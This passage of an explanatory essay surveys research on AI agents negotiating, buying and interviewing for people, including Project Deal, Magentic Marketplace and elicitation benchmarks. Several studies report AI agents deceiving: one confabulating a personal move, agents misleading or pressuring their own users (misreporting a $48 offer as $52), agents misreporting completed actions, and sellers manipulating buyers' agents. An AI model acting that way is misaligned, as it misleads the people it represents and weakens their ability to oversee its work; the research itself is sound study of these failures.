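The researchers call this kind of risk "specification hazard". Instructions cannot cover every situation, and the model fills the gaps in ways that the principal cannot inspect. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight and gets one with an extremely long layover. A bank can make a loan officer more careful by tying a bonus to repayments, but a bonus will not give a language model the information that the traveller left out.

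In the car experiment, the researchers assigned every participant the same goal, so the spread in results reflects how well people described that goal and how good a strategy they suggested. The experiment does not measure how much agents lose by not knowing their principals' wishes, because participants had no wishes of their own to convey. Real buyers also differ in what they want, and Bronevetsky notes that this could make results vary much more.

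In *Alex Imas*, co-host Andrey Fradkin objects that people will use agents built for bargaining, so the wording of their instructions will matter less. Imas agrees, and says the study proves that the effect can exist but does not predict how large it will be. A specialist agent could supply the strategy missing from poorly written instructions, but it would still have to find out which car the buyer wanted.

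### A market for employees' belongings

The people in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) traded their own possessions, so their agents had to learn what each person wanted. In December 2025, the AI company recruited 69 employees from its San Francisco office and gave each $100 to spend. Its language model, Claude, interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Anthropic used the answers to write each agent's instructions. For a week, the agents posted listings and haggled in the company's messaging system without consulting anyone.

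The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. Employees rated individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the ratings were around 4. Of those asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

Two agents lacked facts about the people they represented, and one of them made some up. The first bought its principal a snowboard that suited his taste, not knowing that he already owned the same model. The second, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic describes such details as confabulated and suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person online.

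The interviews captured some wishes that a list of items and prices would have missed. One employee said that the other traders were coworkers and that it was important to seem nice and "not a haggler".

### What a weaker model cost

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, but nobody carried out the deals made in them. In the real market and one of the others, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the remaining two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku.

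| Outcome | Effect of having Opus |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points (not significant) |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 (not significant) |

Both models worked from the same interviews, so missing information about the people they represented cannot explain the gap. Opus bargained better. It started at $60 for a lab-grown ruby and let several interested buyers bid the price up to $65, while Haiku started at $40 for the same ruby and settled for $35. A broken folding bicycle, with the same seller and buyer, sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

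The average item cost about $20, so a difference of roughly $2.50 is considerable in proportion, though the sums were small. In the real market, the average person made 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases, so having Haiku would have cost someone about $14 in worse prices, plus any loss from deals it failed to make. Anthropic warns that the price estimates may be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

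### Why people may not notice a worse deal

Before Anthropic revealed which of the four markets was real, participants ranked their results from all of them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Fairness ratings were almost identical, at 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

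The ranking is weak evidence for this. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant. The markets also produced different sets of purchases and sales, so someone who paid $3 too much for a book they wanted could reasonably prefer the Haiku result. Nobody handed over money or goods in the deals Haiku made, so people had less reason to examine the prices.

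Weak bargaining could still easily go unnoticed. The owner of the bicycle would normally see only that it had sold for $38, not that another agent would have got $65. Participants in the experiment could see the difference because they could look at the other markets. Principals can often spot a mistake about their own wishes once the goods arrive, as the man with two snowboards could, but to detect weak bargaining they need outside evidence, such as recent prices for similar items.

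The market was also unusually friendly. The participants were Anthropic employees who had volunteered to trade with colleagues through agents the company had made, and no business was trying to exploit them. Anthropic calls the experiment a pilot and acknowledges that its participants were self-selected. The company sells AI models, so it benefits from evidence that people like such agents and that better models get better prices. But it published its data and its less flattering results, including the finding that customers might not notice when they lose out.

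In Project Deal, Anthropic employees who asked for aggressive bargaining did not get significantly better prices, but the choice of model made a clear difference. In the car experiment, the instructions mattered a great deal and the model mattered little. This may be because Claude's interviews evened out differences in machine fluency, since employees only had to answer questions, while the car buyers and sellers wrote whole strategies.

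Telling an agent to bargain aggressively may also be a poor test of whether instructions matter. MIT Sloan reports that cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse in an international competition between AI negotiators, though many entrants had expected ruthless agents to win.

### Bad deals despite complete instructions

In a simulation, researchers can know exactly what the principal wants. In October 2025, Microsoft published *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market that Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built to test agents representing customers and businesses. A customer's agent might look for a Mexican restaurant with certain dishes and free parking, question several restaurants' agents, compare their proposals and pay. The researchers invented the customers and businesses, so they could calculate how good each purchase was for the customer.

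The leading models of the time came close to the best possible results only when the search system worked ideally, and they did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received. Speed of response gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as quality did. The agents lacked information about the case because they stopped looking, when they could have learned about better offers by asking or waiting.

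Bansal and colleagues also tested whether businesses could manipulate customers' agents, and found weaknesses across models. More complete instructions from the customer would not necessarily help an agent that believes a seller's false claim. These results are from 2025, and newer models may be harder to fool.

In a more recent test, less capable models agreed to unprofitable contracts more often. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Although the agents had the formulas for calculating profit, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. Mid-level models did so in 0.6%, and the most capable models never did. A company using a weak model could catch these mistakes with a program that calculates the profit before anyone signs.

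A more capable model did not always win a larger share, though. Alibaba's most capable model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to top models from other companies. Project Deal compared two models from one company, so its price results may not apply to markets where people use different companies' models.

Liang and Xu also found that a company sometimes profits more by telling its agent that delay is more or less costly to the company than it really is. The stated cost of delay influenced the division of gains more than anything else in the experiment. The best cost to state depended on the model and on whether the agent was buying or selling.

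### When users stay involved

Project Deal's agents never checked with their principals during a negotiation. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether keeping a user available helps. The study ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models, with another language model playing the user.

| The user's part in the negotiation | Change in payout |
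|---|---|
| Gives only neutral replies, such as "I'll leave it to you" | −0.3% |
| Advises the agent at the start, then gives neutral replies | +7.0% |
| Advises the agent throughout | +13.7% |

The table compares each arrangement with an agent that worked without a user but started with a complete description of the user's preferences. Agents with a user had to ask for this information, so the user did not improve the results by supplying facts that the agent without a user lacked.

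Users may have made their agents tougher instead. The agents tended to make more aggressive opening offers, and payouts rose by 35.8% in a game about the price of a single item. Payouts did not change significantly in two games where each side valued several goods differently and could gain by trading, which is where knowledge of the user's preferences should matter most. The gains in the price game also came at the expense of the other side, which had no user, and they might shrink if both sides had users.

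When a user was present, the agents also made misleading claims or other improper moves against the other side about twice as often, and in 14.3% of games they misled or pressured their own user. One agent told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. This behaviour did not raise payouts. It is also another reason customers may miss a bad outcome, because a user who cannot see the negotiation has only the agent's account of it.

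Users can also keep the final decision and take advice from an AI system. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play three games in which they traded coloured chips in groups of three. Players could use an adviser that suggested offers in one game, a coach that commented on their own ideas in another, and a delegate that acted for them in another. All three assistants used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

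Among participants, 44% preferred the adviser and only 19% preferred the delegate. But only access to the delegate significantly raised a group's total gains. The evidence that individuals gained by delegating was only suggestive.

Zhu and colleagues found that the AI's offers created more value than people's own offers in all three games. People using the adviser or the coach often changed or ignored those offers. The delegate's trades also raised the gains of non-users in the group by 21.6%.

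The experiment could hardly have shown any benefit from people's changes, because the researchers had assigned a value to each colour of chip and players had no private knowledge that might justify rejecting a good offer. In Project Deal, an employee who could reject purchases might have turned down some bargains, but he would also have stopped the purchase of the second snowboard. An agent could provide much of that benefit by asking for approval only when a purchase is expensive or unlike anything its principal has described.

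### A penalty for seeming to be an AI

Even a well-informed, skilful agent may get less because of how people treat it. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people played a game in which at least two of three players had to agree on how to divide 12 points. The screen described each opponent as human or AI, but people made every decision.

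In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned about 18% less than those labelled human. They were left out of agreements somewhat more often, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the agreements they joined. When players labelled human faced one opponent with each label, they first offered 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI.

The penalty was almost as large when participants learned that the AI players were acting for a person (£0.148 a round) as when the AI players were described as independent (£0.160). Participants may have expected AI players to accept less, or cared less about treating them fairly, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also cannot show whether AI agents would treat one another this way.

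### What a human broker would have known

AI agents are likely to spread first in markets where people already use intermediaries, such as property, insurance, job search and financial services, according to MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*. The intermediaries they replace learn things about a client that a short interview would miss. An estate agent who shows someone six houses sees which rooms they linger in, and may realise that they care more about quiet than about the extra bedroom they asked for. A broker who had dealt with the snowboarder before might have remembered his last purchase, or at least phoned him before buying.

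A human broker would also know without being told that splitting the difference can close a deal, and that a client may care more about staying on good terms with a coworker than about an extra $5. People may also offer an AI agent less because it is a machine, a disadvantage a human broker would not face.

But brokers do not always use what they could learn. In the research that Liberti and Petersen cite, portfolios reflected the broker more than the client. In the car experiment, everyone had the same AI model, and the results depended on how well each client wrote. A broker's clients don't have to write because the broker asks them questions, and Claude's interviews partly did the same.

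Hiring a human broker was never realistic for most of the goods in Project Deal. The average deal was worth about $21.50, so a 6% commission would have paid $1.29. Many of these items would probably have gone unsold without an AI agent, so an occasional duplicate purchase may be acceptable. A house sale, by contrast, pays a broker enough to spend days with the client. An AI agent handling a house sale should ask questions for much longer than ten minutes, since missing a single preference could harm its principal far more than weak bargaining over the price.

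## Telling an AI agent what you want, or showing it

People can write down what they want an AI agent to do, let it study their past choices, or answer its questions. *Should I State or Should I Show?*, by Ellis and Huang, reports an experiment comparing written instructions with past choices. The experiment used gambles because people differ in their attitudes to risk, while everyone knows the prizes and odds.

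### Thirteen pairs of lotteries

The 267 participants, all U.S. adults, first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their choices as they did so. Finally, they chose for themselves from 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to test the agents.

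Ellis and Huang set up two agents for each participant, both using Claude Opus 4.5. One received the 13 earlier choices and the other the written instructions. Participants earned about $12 on average, including $5 for finishing. Most of the rest depended on the result of one lottery, and a random draw decided whether to use the participant's choice of lottery or an agent's. Participants therefore had a reason to inform both agents well.

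| What the agent received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices from easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| A description that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Many people make similar choices, so an agent that knew nothing about a participant still got between eight and nine of the 13 decisions right. Written instructions added less than one correct decision, and past choices added slightly more than one. The difference between the two methods is statistically significant but less than half a decision. An agent shown two choices from the harder pairs did as well as one given written instructions.

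A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the same 13 choices, predicted 75% of the new ones, so the agent was probably extracting most of the information in those choices. The design also favoured past choices, because the new problems closely resembled the old ones.

### Why people's own descriptions fell short

Claude wrote its descriptions using only the 13 choices, and they worked almost as well as the choices themselves. A written description can therefore convey nearly all of the information in the choices, though the participants' own descriptions conveyed less. Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into writing.

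Some of the gap may instead reflect how little effort participants made. Participants wrote an average of 239 characters and Claude wrote 1,546. Better instructions could improve only one agent's choice in one lottery, so participants had little reason to write more. When the researchers repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, the AI-written descriptions predicted 71% of choices, no better than people's own.

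Other participants probably could not have described their preferences even with more time. Someone may prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but also prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. Both chances in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first, so standard theory predicts the same preference in both. A person who chooses this way might write "I like to play safe", which is wrong about the second pair. For each such reversal in a participant's early choices, the agent that used instructions was 4.1 percentage points less accurate, and the agent that used choices was 2.6 points less accurate.

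Participants were also poor judges of which method suited them. Each had to pick one of the two agents to make a further set of decisions. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which is not significantly better than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do better, so the poor picks came from mistaken beliefs about accuracy. Those who picked the agent given their instructions thought it was more accurate, when on average it was less accurate. Participants who chose the agent shown their past choices were right on average but greatly overestimated its advantage.

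A developer could not solve this by always using past choices, because written instructions worked better for 28% of participants.

### What past choices leave out

Suppose a British investor has bought the cheaper of two American share funds every year for eight years. Both funds hold the same shares, but the more expensive one also protects investors against changes in the exchange rate. She did not need that protection because she planned to retire to Florida and spend dollars, but last month she decided to stay in Leeds.

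An agent that studies her eight purchases will buy the cheaper fund again. Her record fits both someone who wants the lowest fee and someone who expects to spend dollars, and more purchases of the same fund would not show which she is. With £200,000 invested and fees of 0.1% and 0.35%, the cheaper fund saves her £500 a year, but if the dollar falls by 10% against the pound, she loses about £20,000 that the other fund would have protected. The mortgage models had the same problem, because their repayment records did not show that lenders had stopped screening.

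A written instruction would help if it gave her reason. The agent would know when to reconsider if she wrote "Buy the cheaper fund, because I'll be spending dollars", but not if she wrote "Always buy the cheaper fund", which omits the reason, as her record does. But she may never have thought to mention Florida, because it had been obvious to her for eight years.

Past choices also cover only the options a person had. The research on brokers' clients suggests that if a broker picked the investor's funds, her record may reveal more about the broker than about her.

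An agent given both kinds of information has to choose which to follow when they conflict. Ellis and Huang looked at lottery pairs where a participant's instructions and past choices pointed to different answers. Agents given both followed the instructions 67% of the time with Claude and 49% with GPT-5.4. The investor could therefore end up with a different fund depending on which company's model she used.

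### Letting the agent ask

Asking the investor where she expects to spend the money would settle her case. Drawing out information through questions, conversation or observed choices is called elicitation. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test with a language model, in which GPT-4 questioned people about their preferences for five minutes. Each of the 388 participants answered questions on one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept.

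Depending on the group, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or invented examples for people to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences or rated existing articles. Everyone then judged new cases, and the researchers measured how well GPT-4 predicted their answers.

Questions worked better than written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the researchers also counted how quickly the model learned. None of the differences on the topic of stealing bread was statistically significant. Participants found answering questions no more demanding than writing, and often less demanding.

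Li and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to ask questions, but an agent in ordinary use has to notice that information is missing and decide to ask for it.

### Agents that seldom ask

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this with 500 reports of software faults. They used GPT-4o to remove much of the detail from each report and gave the shortened version to coding agents. GPT-4o also played the user, using the full report to answer the agents' questions.

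The agents almost never asked questions unless they were encouraged to. When the instructions merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask in 44% of the cases where it should have, and Claude Haiku 3.5 failed in 97%. Telling the agents that questions were critical to success cut Sonnet 4's failures to 18%, but Qwen 3 Coder, an Alibaba model, still never asked.

The researchers then required the agents to ask questions. Success rates rose by as much as 74% compared with working from the shortened report alone, and Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports. Qwen asked an average of 6.02 questions per task and Sonnet 4 asked 4.03, but they obtained about the same amount of information. Sonnet 4 read the code first and asked only about what it could not find there. Meta's Llama 3.1 asked an average of 2.61 questions, but they were vague and it obtained much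 less information.

An agent can fail a whole task by not asking about a few missing details. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five essential details hidden or made vague, so that an agent could succeed only by asking about all of them. Four leading models of early 2026 solved 67% to 91% of the tasks with full information, but only 1% to 39% when they had to decide what to ask, even though one success in three attempts counted as solving a task.

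Claude Opus 4.6 did best, asking about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it were equally likely to miss each gap, independently of the others, it would ask about all four gaps in a typical task in about 14% of attempts.

Training can make a model better at asking for missing information. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions and covering the gaps in what it had been told. The model then asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work.

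### When asking does not help

Newer models still ask few questions. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 web tasks such as ordering food or comparing products. A language model played 44 invented users, rewriting the tasks in each user's words and answering the agents' questions. The agents averaged 69% with the original wording and 44% with the rewritten requests. They asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and only 24% of the questions were about something the user had left out.

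Agents' mistakes lowered the scores more than missing information did. In 60% of the cases where rewriting hurt, the agent tried to do what the user asked and got it wrong, while only 17% resulted purely from requirements the user never mentioned. When the researchers forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its score on the rewritten requests barely changed, from 43.4% to 42.1%.

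This does not contradict the results from *Ambig-SWE*, where the researchers had removed details that the agents needed. Questions help when missing information is what prevents the agent from succeeding and the agent asks for it. Simulated users may also make missing information look less important than it is. Li and colleagues cite a study that replaced simulated users with 451 people and found that the simulated users' initial requests were more complete.

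*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that access to a simulated human partner raised agents' success rates by an average of 8.4 percentage points, though the benefit varied greatly and the models tested were older. On research tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 delivered a proposal 87% of the time but made little use of its partner, and none of its proposals met the required standard.

### Answers that come too late

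In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of an answer changes as an agent works. They left one piece of information out of the instructions and supplied it at a set point, whether or not the agent had asked. The table gives the success rates on short tasks that used software tools, again counting a task as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

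| When the agent received the missing information | Goal was missing | Data source or other input was missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Knowing the goal from the start added 40 percentage points, but learning it 30% of the way through added only 10. Almost everything an agent does depends on the goal, so an agent that learns it late has already done work based on a wrong assumption. A missing data source affects fewer steps, and the agent can sometimes find the source itself. Each column is based on a small number of tasks, so the overall decline is more reliable than any single figure.

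In a separate test of 300 sessions, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Claude asked its first halfway through. By then, an answer about the goal had lost most of its value.

An agent cannot ask everything at the start, though. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a written description of a database task but no access to the database, it asked about only 11% of the gaps in the description, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. An agent should therefore ask about the purpose of a task before it begins and about details as it comes across them.

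### From client to adviser to AI

An AI agent may also get its instructions from a professional acting for someone else. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg and colleagues, 2026) analyses this arrangement in Switzerland, Germany and Austria. A client tells a wealth manager about her wishes and circumstances. They agree a mandate that sets out how to handle her money, and the manager turns it into instructions for an AI system. The manager is then both the client's agent and the AI's principal.

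Kurz and colleagues divide the total loss into what goes missing at each step. Let V measure how well a decision serves the goals in the agreed mandate when all the facts are known. Then:

Total loss = [V(full) − V(disclosed)] + [V(disclosed) − V(written)] + [V(written) − V(issued)]

Here "full" is the best decision with complete information, "disclosed" is the best given what the client told the manager, "written" is the best according to the manager's instructions, and "issued" is what the AI recommends. The client may hide a fact for privacy or tax reasons, or not realise that it matters. The manager may leave out or misstate what the client said. The AI may fail to follow its instructions.

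In one example, an entrepreneur has €4 million from selling a business and may have to make a large payment within a year. If the payment is €0.2 million, the best of three portfolios keeps €1.2 million readily available. If it is €1.8 million, only the portfolio with €2 million available is safe. If she never mentions the payment, the AI receives the same information in both cases, so no model, however capable, can be sure of choosing the best portfolio. The AI can ask her, or it can choose the safe portfolio and give up some return if the payment is small.

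The researchers also simulated eight cases based on four invented mandates, using a program that followed its instructions exactly. Leaving out what the client owed led to two recommendations with too little available cash. When the instructions omitted the manager's costs and limited staff time, the program made two recommendations that the manager could not have supervised properly. Cutting the weight given to the client's interests from 85–98% to 35% changed four choices, but none broke a rule, so a reviewer who checked only for rule violations would have missed the mistake.

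Even correct weights can mislead a client. Kurz and colleagues measured client and manager outcomes on different scales, so in the mandate that gave the client 85% of the weight, one euro for the manager counted as much as €1.76 for her. In six of the eight cases, the program chose a more expensive service than the one best for the client. This cost the client between €1,178 and €2,264, by the study's measure, and earned the manager between €3,062 and €10,381. Better information about the client would not remove this loss, because the loss comes from the manager's own interests.

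In a further test, AI agents that could ask for missing facts reached the right decision in all 32 cases under each of three styles of instruction, using 20 to 26 questions in total. Each question cost the client €75 and took half an hour of the manager's time. In four cases, the right decision was to make no recommendation. If an adviser lacks necessary information about the client, European Union rules forbid a recommendation, while Swiss law requires the adviser to warn the client that it cannot assess whether the investment is suitable.

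The researchers invented these clients and decided in advance which facts mattered and what the answers were. A real adviser has no such list, and a mandate that was complete when the client signed it can go out of date. The investor who decided to stay in Leeds would need to tell her adviser, or the adviser would have to ask again.

### Wishes that people recognise only when a case arises

In the 2023 experiment by Li and colleagues, one participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted an address ending in ".edu". The participant reported the rule honestly but did not know it was wrong until an exception appeared. Asking for the rule again would probably have produced the same answer. For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with people's written rules than with no information about those people.

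Concrete examples can bring out some of this knowledge. For email addresses, asking about invented examples was the only style of questioning that did significantly better than having no information. But a model can show people only the examples it generates, and these may not include the case that would change someone's mind.

An agent can also show its principal a decision before carrying it out. A house buyer who cannot describe what she dislikes may still know at once that a particular house is wrong, and she can reject it without explaining why. Some of the simulated users in *PersonaCUABench* asked for a draft or a chance to review the agent's work. When the agent stopped as they had asked, the scoring program counted it as a failure. Such stops made up 11% of the cases with lower scores, or 20% among expert users. Training agents on scores like these could teach them not to wait for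 approval.

Approval works only if people can see what they are approving. Li and colleagues found that when agents failed to complete an action such as a booking, simulated users still considered 56% of the tasks done when the agent delivered its result, but only 27% after seeing what had changed on the website. Some users had asked the agent to stop early, but agents also misreported what they had done.

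The investor could easily approve the wrong fund as well, because a request to buy the cheaper fund for a ninth year would look normal to her. She would be more likely to notice the problem if the agent showed her both funds and explained that the higher fee pays for protection against a falling dollar.

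## AI interviewers and what people tell them

An AI agent can question both its own principal and the other party to a decision. M.'s loan officer learned about the second job by talking to him, and officers in Zhejiang met each applicant online for half an hour. If software can hold such conversations, a lender or employer that automates could keep at least some of the information its staff used to gather. The largest test so far was in hiring.

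### Interviews for call-centre jobs

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a field experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits staff for other firms. Between March and June 2025, PSG received 70,884 applications for customer-service jobs in the Philippines that paid about $280 to $435 a month. The company randomly assigned 40,103 eligible applications to an AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human recruiter and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

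The AI interviewer spoke to applicants by telephone. It told them at the start that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the decision. AI and human interviewers used the same guide of up to 14 topics, including commuting, shift work, experience and career goals, and both could ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took tests of English and analytical skills. A human recruiter reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test results before deciding whether to offer a job.

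| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Were still in the job a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% |

All three differences are statistically significant. They surprised the firm's recruiters. Only 15% of the recruiters surveyed had predicted more offers after AI interviews, and 61% had expected the interviews to be worse.

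After an AI interview, 68% of offers led to a job start, compared with 65% after a human one. This suggests that recruiters had not simply become more lenient, because then more of the people they chose should have dropped out before starting. Of those who started work, 82% in both groups were still in the job a month later. The AI interviews seem to have helped the firm pick people who would turn up, but not people who would stay longer.

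A slower process may explain some of this. Among people hired after applying remotely, the median time from first interview contact to offer was 6.7 days with an AI interviewer and 2.6 days with a human one. Applicants often apply to several recruitment firms at once, so those still available after a longer wait may have wanted the job more or had fewer alternatives.

In an updated version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the hired workers' productivity did not decline. Google Cloud helped fund the research, and Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended.

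### More topics and fewer early endings

The firm had transcripts for 34,109 applications. Half of the AI interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. The averages were closer, at 6.8 topics for AI interviews and 5.5 for human ones.

Part of this gap arose because recruiters stopped about a quarter of their interviews early after finding that the applicant did not meet a requirement, such as living close enough to the job, while the AI did so in about 7% of its interviews. An employer learns little of use by continuing to interview an applicant who cannot get to work. The AI system also failed in 7% of its interviews, and in 5% the applicant refused to continue talking to a machine.

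Applicants also had more exchanges with the AI than with human interviewers, asked fewer questions and gave fewer short acknowledgements such as "mm". In human interviews, all three patterns were associated with a better chance of an offer, so Jabarian and Henkel conclude that the AI drew out more information relevant to hiring. But offers reflect what recruiters reward, which may differ from what makes a good employee. Applicants' questions can also reveal what they care about.

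Consistency is a more convincing explanation for the AI's advantage. Suppose one recruiter always asks about night shifts and another often forgets. If the second recruiter's notes don't mention night shifts, a reader can't tell whether the applicant was willing to work them or was never asked. When every applicant gets the question, the answers are easier to compare, which makes them harder information in Liberti and Petersen's sense. The 2026 version of the study describes the AI's interviews as more uniform than the recruiters' but still responsive to each applicant. Jabarian and Henkel expect the greatest benefit in organisations where many employees conduct the same interview. PSG had 131 recruiters reviewing applications. A small bank with one experienced loan officer would have less inconsistency to remove.

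### Deciding from a recording

Recruiters rated each interview from 1 to 3. Among applicants who came to a recruitment centre, they rated AI interviews slightly higher than interviews they had conducted themselves, 2.01 against 1.90 on average, but relied on those ratings less. When a recruiter had conducted the interview, a rating one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by 9.1 percentage points. After an AI interview, the increase was 4.4 points, and the English test counted for more. With further controls, the drop was smaller, from 10.0 to 7.1 points.

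Distant managers at the bank in Argentina had similarly given less weight to officers' grades and more to audited figures. But those managers were discounting other people's judgement, while PSG's recruiters discounted their own ratings of applicants. The recruiters seem to have been less sure of an impression formed from a recording. The shift was larger among those who considered interviews more important than tests.

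A transcript allows several people to judge the same conversation, lets a manager check it for unfair treatment, and remains available after the recruiter leaves. These advantages do not explain the AI's better results, because the firm also recorded human interviews. The difference was that after an AI interview, the person making the decision had not taken part in the conversation.

Transcription turns what an applicant said into hard information but loses much of how they said it. A transcript of M.'s call would include the second job but not the pause before he mentioned it. A recording would preserve the pause, but someone would have to listen for it. Neither would let a curious loan officer ask who had offered him the job. At PSG's recruitment centres, some information was lost even before transcription, because the AI spoke to applicants by telephone, whereas human recruiters met them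 face to face.

### Who chooses an AI interviewer

Of the applicants who chose between a human and an AI interviewer, 78% picked the AI. Convenience and the procedure both favoured the AI, so this figure does not show how many people prefer talking to a machine. The AI could interview people immediately and at any hour, which matters to someone applying for several jobs. Applicants who did not choose in time got a call from the AI, which explained how it worked and then asked them to decide. The AI's share was 82% among remote applicants and 69% among those already at a recruitment centre, where its convenience probably mattered less.

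Applicants who chose the AI interviewer did slightly worse on the tests, scoring 3.14 out of 6 in English compared with 3.37 for those who chose a person. An employer that offers the choice may therefore learn a little about applicants from which interviewer they pick.

Fear of unfair treatment may also have played a part. In the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025), Jabarian reports that 80% of women and 76% of men chose the AI. In the applicant survey, 3.3% of those interviewed by the AI said they had felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a recruiter. Only 14% of those invited completed the survey, so these rates may not represent all applicants.

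A long AI interview can put applicants off. In *Better Together* (2025), an experiment with 30- to 40-minute AI interviews, only about a quarter of invited applicants completed one. Finishing may show that someone wants the job, but an employer that relies on this signal loses good applicants who didn't have time to finish.

### Talking without a human listener

Researchers have begun to use AI interviewers to study people's opinions and experiences. *Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) compared four kinds of interview. Doctoral students or recent graduates conducted the human-led interviews, and eight doctoral students in sociology graded the transcripts without being told which kind each was. They graded each transcript twice, once against what a top expert could achieve by text chat and once against what the expert could achieve face to face.

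| Interview | Grade against an expert using text chat | Grade against an expert face to face |
|---|---|---|
| AI, by voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| AI, by text | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Human, by text | 2.8 | 2.3 |

The AI did better than human interviewers when both used text. When it used voice, it did about as well as humans interviewing in person. But the graders saw only transcripts, so face-to-face interviewers got no credit for anything they learned from a participant's expression or tone. Grading was also fairly subjective. In an earlier exercise with 20 AI interviews, the correlation between two graders' marks for the same transcript was only 0.41.

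People also say more to an AI interviewer than they write on a form. When Geiecke and Jaravel asked Americans what made their lives meaningful, those interviewed by the AI wrote 142% more words than those given empty text boxes. Geiecke and Jaravel also interviewed 422 French voters a week before the 2024 legislative election, and some of the voters said they preferred the AI because it did not judge them.

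Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a human or an AI interviewer, both using text chat. The interviews were about seeking help with academic work, including times when the student had needed help but not asked for it. The AI asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65% more text in a similar amount of time. The study found no difference in how specific the answers were, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale.

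Students pressed a button to skip a question 22 times, always when the AI was interviewing them. Refusing a machine may feel less rude than refusing a person. This lets people avoid questions they would rather not answer, but a lender could lose the answers it most needs.

The lack of a human listener can therefore reduce both embarrassment and effort. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), some participants said they felt less social pressure, while others said they gave shallower answers because they had nobody to keep interested. A survey study, *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026), links deep disclosure to seeing an AI as non-human and feeling understood by it. But people may have come to feel understood only after confiding in the AI.

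An AI interviewer can also miss discomfort that a person might notice. In interviews described in *InterviewPlayground* (2026), people who disliked discussing subjects such as discrimination often did not tell the AI, but reported the questions or left a note in the survey afterwards. A human interviewer who saw them hesitate could have changed the subject or asked more gently.

### From job applicants to borrowers

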